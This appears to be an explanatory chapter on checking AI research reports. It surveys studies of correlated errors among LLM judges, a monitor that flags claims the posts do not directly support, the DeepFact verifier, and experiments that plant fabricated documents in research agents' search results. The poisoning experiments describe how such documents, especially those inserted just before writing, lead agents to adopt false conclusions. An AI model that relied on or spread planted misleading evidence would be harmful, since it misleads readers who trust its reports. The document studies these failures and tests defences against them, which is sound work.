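Suppose a reviewer thinks that each of the two figures has a 95% chance of being right, and that the assumption of an unchanged user count has a 30% chance. If these are independent, the chance that the argument for the rate holds is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 27%. Confirming both figures raises this only to 30%. Finding out whether the user count changed raises it to about 90% if the count stayed the same, and lowers it to zero if it didn't. So when a report's citations are already accurate, checking them again adds little.

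### More reviewers on the same evidence

Hu and colleagues found that truthful posts led most models to accept rumours that the posts did not establish. They also tested whether further review would correct this.

Without any review, the four model families accepted, on average, between about 65% and 77% of rumours. The researchers tested majority voting by having five separate runs of a model read the same posts, and accepting a rumour if at least three runs did. This system accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the model family. The researchers then gave the original posts and the five reports, with their reasoning, to another model acting as a judge. The judge accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%, so neither step lowered the acceptance rate much.

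Voting helps only when reviewers are usually right and make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each accept an unsupported claim 30% of the time, a majority accepts it about 16% of the time. If the individual rate is 70%, the majority rate rises to about 84%. In this experiment the five runs also used the same model and posts, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

Telling two small models to reason step by step about the same posts did not help either. Their acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours rose from 67.8% to 70.9% for one and from 74.9% to 81.7% for the other. The models' reported confidence did not show whether they were right. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, in at least half of all runs, the model reported a confidence of 0.8 or more in its first reading and then accepted the rumour.

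These results are weaker evidence about strong reviewers. The judge was a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it worked alone. None of the 14 models was among the strongest of 2026, and their acceptance rates varied widely. Claude 3 Haiku accepted the rumours in 91.5% of runs and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 in 42.4%. A better judge might reject many more rumours, but it would still have only the same posts to work from.

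### How many independent votes a panel has

A standard formula estimates how much evidence a panel of judges provides when their errors are correlated:

*effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as *n* judges if *r* is 0 and as one judge if *r* is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1 ÷ 0.39).

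Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Treating each judge's vote as separate evidence therefore counts some evidence more than once, as counting one survey twice would.

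A panel can still be better than a single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product labels for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations. Because their errors were correlated, the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

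In the medical device example, a second reviewer from another model family might notice the mismatch between 2021 and 2025. That would be an improvement, but no panel that reads only the two pages can find out that the device is more dangerous than its rival.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

Hu and colleagues also built a program that warns a model before it judges a claim. For each post, GPT-4.1-mini decides whether the post establishes the claim by itself, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant. The program then calculates how strongly the posts as a whole promote the claim:

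*promotion = (establishing posts + suggestive posts − opposing posts) ÷ half the number of posts*

It rounds the half up to a whole number and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It issues a warning if promotion is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim.

Suppose the claim is that an airport has closed. Four of seven posts describe delays and stranded passengers, one reports a plane taking off, and two are irrelevant. Promotion is (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, and no post establishes the closure, so the program warns the model. It would not warn the model if one of the posts quoted an official notice of the closure.

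The monitor flagged 91.1% of 158 misleading feeds and only 4.4% of 158 ordinary ones. But the ordinary feeds were an easy test, because they were made up of randomly selected posts about the same event, in chronological order, and few of the posts were related to the rumour. These feeds had an average promotion score of 0.09, so there was rarely anything to flag.

A harder test is whether the monitor avoids warning about true claims when the posts do promote them. It found a post that directly established the claim in only 38.8% of 80 such feeds. The paper doesn't give the share of these feeds that triggered a warning, but its other figures limit the possible range. Promotion scores averaged 0.889 and cannot exceed 1, so at most 22% of the feeds could have scored below 0.5. The monitor must therefore have warned about between 39% and 61% of the true claims.

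The program's design causes some of these warnings. If a claim follows only from several posts together, the program labels each post as suggestive. It would therefore warn about both the true conclusion about Ruiz and the false one about Berg, just as Chen and colleagues' one-source rule would reject both.

The researchers then measured whether the warnings improved the decisions of four small models. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original feeds and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on new feeds about fictional people and places.

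Much of this gain may come from greater caution. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that never accepted anything would be right 158 ÷ 238 = 66.4% of the time. With the monitor, the four models were right 68.3% to 76.8% of the time on the fictional feeds and less often on the original ones.

The models could also give a third answer, "uncertain", which they could not give in the comparison without the monitor. It counted as correct for every rumour, and the warning included an instruction to use it if the posts only suggested the claim. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the extra answer. Offering "uncertain" without the warning would have shown how much the monitor itself contributes.

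Hu and colleagues propose extending the monitor to claims that depend on several posts. It would list the premises, link each one to a post and check the steps between them, in effect building a citation chain. For now, they suggest that an "uncertain" answer should prompt a person to check whether the posts together establish the claim.

### Checking claims against the wider literature

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, look beyond the evidence a report cites, because a cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or selective. Their verifier works as follows:

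1. It reads the whole report to determine what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several search queries intended to cover different parts of the relevant literature.
3. It finds documents through Google, and a language model summarises each one.
4. It asks further questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If it doesn't, and its budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

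The questions in step 4 could help with the medical device example. If a summary says only that the device has 3 million users, the model might generate a follow-up question about the year, and the verifier could then search for the 2021 count. But the verifier has no separate step for finding bridging assumptions, so this depends on whether the model generates that question.

The researchers tested it on 621 sentences from 15 research reports in five fields. A sentence counted as unsupported if the evidence contradicted any part of it or left any part unresolved.

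| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Four older fact-checkers (GPT-4.1) | 52.5–58.5% | negligible |
| Best general research agent (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact, one claim at a time (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact, ten related claims at a time (GPT-4.1) | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact, one claim at a time (GPT-5) | 87.2% | not given |

The older fact-checkers mostly compare single facts with search snippets and tend to reject a claim when they find no matching passage. General research agents often make the opposite mistake and accept a document because it is about the same topic. Huang and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to its detailed questions.

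Even the GPT-5 version passed nearly one in five unsupported sentences, judging by its published scores and the make-up of the test. Cost also limits its use. Checking 300 claims one at a time with GPT-4.1 would cost about $350, while checking them in groups of ten would cost about $63.

The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because experts revised the test's labels after reading verdicts from earlier versions of the same verifier. If a persuasive but wrong verdict changed a label, the test would later count the verifier's mistake as correct. The researchers recognise that repeated revisions can fit a test to the verifier's tendencies, and they plan regular expert reviews to correct this.

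Some of the false claims in the test merge separate facts misleadingly, reverse cause and effect, or apply a result too broadly. Others have simpler faults, such as invented references. The accuracy figures cover all the false claims together, so they don't show how well the verifier detects faulty combinations.

New sources can also lead to new combination errors. The researchers tried the verifier on a claim from an older test set: medication for attention deficit disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supplied with the claim supports it, but the verifier rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

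A citation check would have missed this useful evidence. But the newer studies cover a broader set of conditions, including high blood pressure, so they do not necessarily contradict a claim about serious events. Reynolds's method requires a reviewer to compare the outcomes before rejecting the claim.

### Experts who missed errors in their own field

To create the labels, Huang and colleagues asked doctoral students who had published in the relevant field to check reports on questions the students had written. The researchers already knew whether 143 of the claims were true (120 were false), but the students did not know which claims those were.

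Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. They made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones.

The experts then reviewed verdicts and reasons from three increasingly capable AI verifiers, one per round. They were told that both the verifiers and their own earlier answers could be wrong. After the third round, they were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. They were therefore much better at weighing evidence given to them than at finding all of it themselves.

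In the audits, experts who had been wrong adopted an AI verifier's correct verdict on 22.4% of the claims, while experts who had been right adopted a wrong one on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both the expert and the verifier had been wrong, and the expert never found the right answer.

AI reviewers showed a similar pattern. When one verifier chose between its own verdict and another's, the result was more accurate than the other verifier's verdicts alone. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker verifier chose. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits such a review more than the reviewer's skill does. Each verifier had searched separately, which may explain why a second opinion helped here but hardly did in the rumour experiment, where all the reviewers read the same posts.

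Additional human reviewers may not give independent opinions. In a pilot study, second annotators whose expertise did not quite match the topic often deferred to the first, which increased agreement but not accuracy. A team could avoid some of this deference by having the second reviewer search and reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

### Models that recognise false documents but still use them

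Checking may also work better as a separate task from writing. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models that could recognise a misleading document when asked to check it often adopted its conclusion when they used it for research. Because the documents were themselves false, the study provides evidence about checking again as a remedy, but not about how a report goes wrong with accurate sources.

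The researchers paired each of 100 research tasks with a false conclusion, then had a language model write documents supporting it in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and forum posts. One set described a made-up feature of a chemistry program. According to these documents, the feature solved a common problem and 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

Five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only the 5,933 that all five labeled misleading. This selection guaranteed the perfect recognition rate, so the rate does not measure how well the models detect false documents in general. But three of the five models also powered the research agents in the main experiments, so the difference between checking and research cannot be due only to weaker research models.

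The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on the three models. They counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion. No report did so without misleading documents, but on average 54.7% did with one and 61.0% with three.

The stage at which the documents first appeared made a large difference:

| First appearance of the misleading documents | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
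|---|---|
| In the first search | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 44.2% |
| After the last search, just before writing | 85.5% |

One explanation for the gap is that an agent that finds a false document early may later find evidence against it, but can't do so once it has stopped searching. Differences in exposure may also explain part of the gap, because the documents in the middle row appeared only if they were relevant to a search, whereas those in the last row were added directly to the final results.

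Zhu, Li and colleagues also tested two defences on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, given before the research began, to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The other was a second agent that identified the claims in the finished report that mattered most to the conclusion, searched for evidence on each, and then kept, corrected, qualified or removed it.

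| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Second agent after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Each defence helped, but the results depended heavily on the model. Using both worked best for two of the three models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest, adoption fell from 76% to 57% with the instruction and to 58% with the second agent, but only to 62% with both.

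The second agent used the same model as the first and searched the same collection, including the misleading documents, so it could find a false document again and count it as confirmation. The researchers suggest this is why the two defences together did worse for Intern-S1-Pro. A second reviewer of an ordinary report faces a similar problem if a search for "4 incidents per million users" returns articles that copied the rate from the report.

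Two other studies suggest that research agents check too little unless prompted. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong answer while leaving the correct records available. Agents that adopted the wrong answer tended to search for less time and consult fewer of those records.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found that agents rarely obtained strict verification of a false claim once they had adopted it. Even when they found the correction this way, agents with a defence didn't always use it. They abandoned the claim in 81.8% of cases at the first level of the test and in 66.7% at the second and third.

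Zhu, Li and colleagues recommend checking evidence throughout the research and again when the agent writes its conclusions. That final check seems especially important for a report that combines accurate sources, because some bridging assumptions only arise when the agent puts the facts together.

### Searching for the missing premise

None of these experiments isolates the effect of searching for the bridging assumption. The closest is *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which looks for false assumptions in users' questions. A language model rewrites the question as a statement, lists its explicit and implicit assumptions, and checks them against retrieved evidence. A similar procedure could list the assumptions behind a report's conclusion.

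The paper also finds that weak checking of this kind makes answers to general questions worse. A checker could likewise make a report worse by wrongly objecting to sound assumptions.

*Symposium* (2026) describes a shared record where AI agents doing scientific research can enter such premises. An author can declare an assumption without evidence, but must explain why the argument includes it. Other agents can then see the gap and cite the assumption in a proposal to obtain the missing evidence. Line 3 of the device chain needs this kind of entry because the number of users in 2021 has no source.

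A reviewer with that chain would search for the number of users in 2021 to check whether it is above 1.5 million, the point at which the ranking reverses. The search terms should not include the 3 million or the rate of 4, because they would favour pages that repeat the report's figures.

If the search finds 0.6 million users, the ranking reverses. If it finds 2.9 million, the rate is about 4.1 per million and the ranking stands, as long as the chain's other assumptions hold. If it finds nothing, the report can still accurately say that the device had the lower rate only if it had more than 1.5 million users in 2021, so readers know what figure to look for.

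The same kind of search can also find support for a true conclusion that a joint check has rejected. For example, if the cited pages omit Ruiz's years in office, the check may reject the conclusion about her, but a search could find another source that gives those years.

Some assumptions are harder to look up, such as whether two pages rely on separate surveys. A search for contrary studies also has to go beyond the documents a report cites, which SmoothScore doesn't do. In Reynolds's example of lawyers reviewing AI drafts, someone would need to measure the catch rate separately for each AI system. If nobody has, another search won't settle the question, and the report should say that the ranking of the systems is untested.
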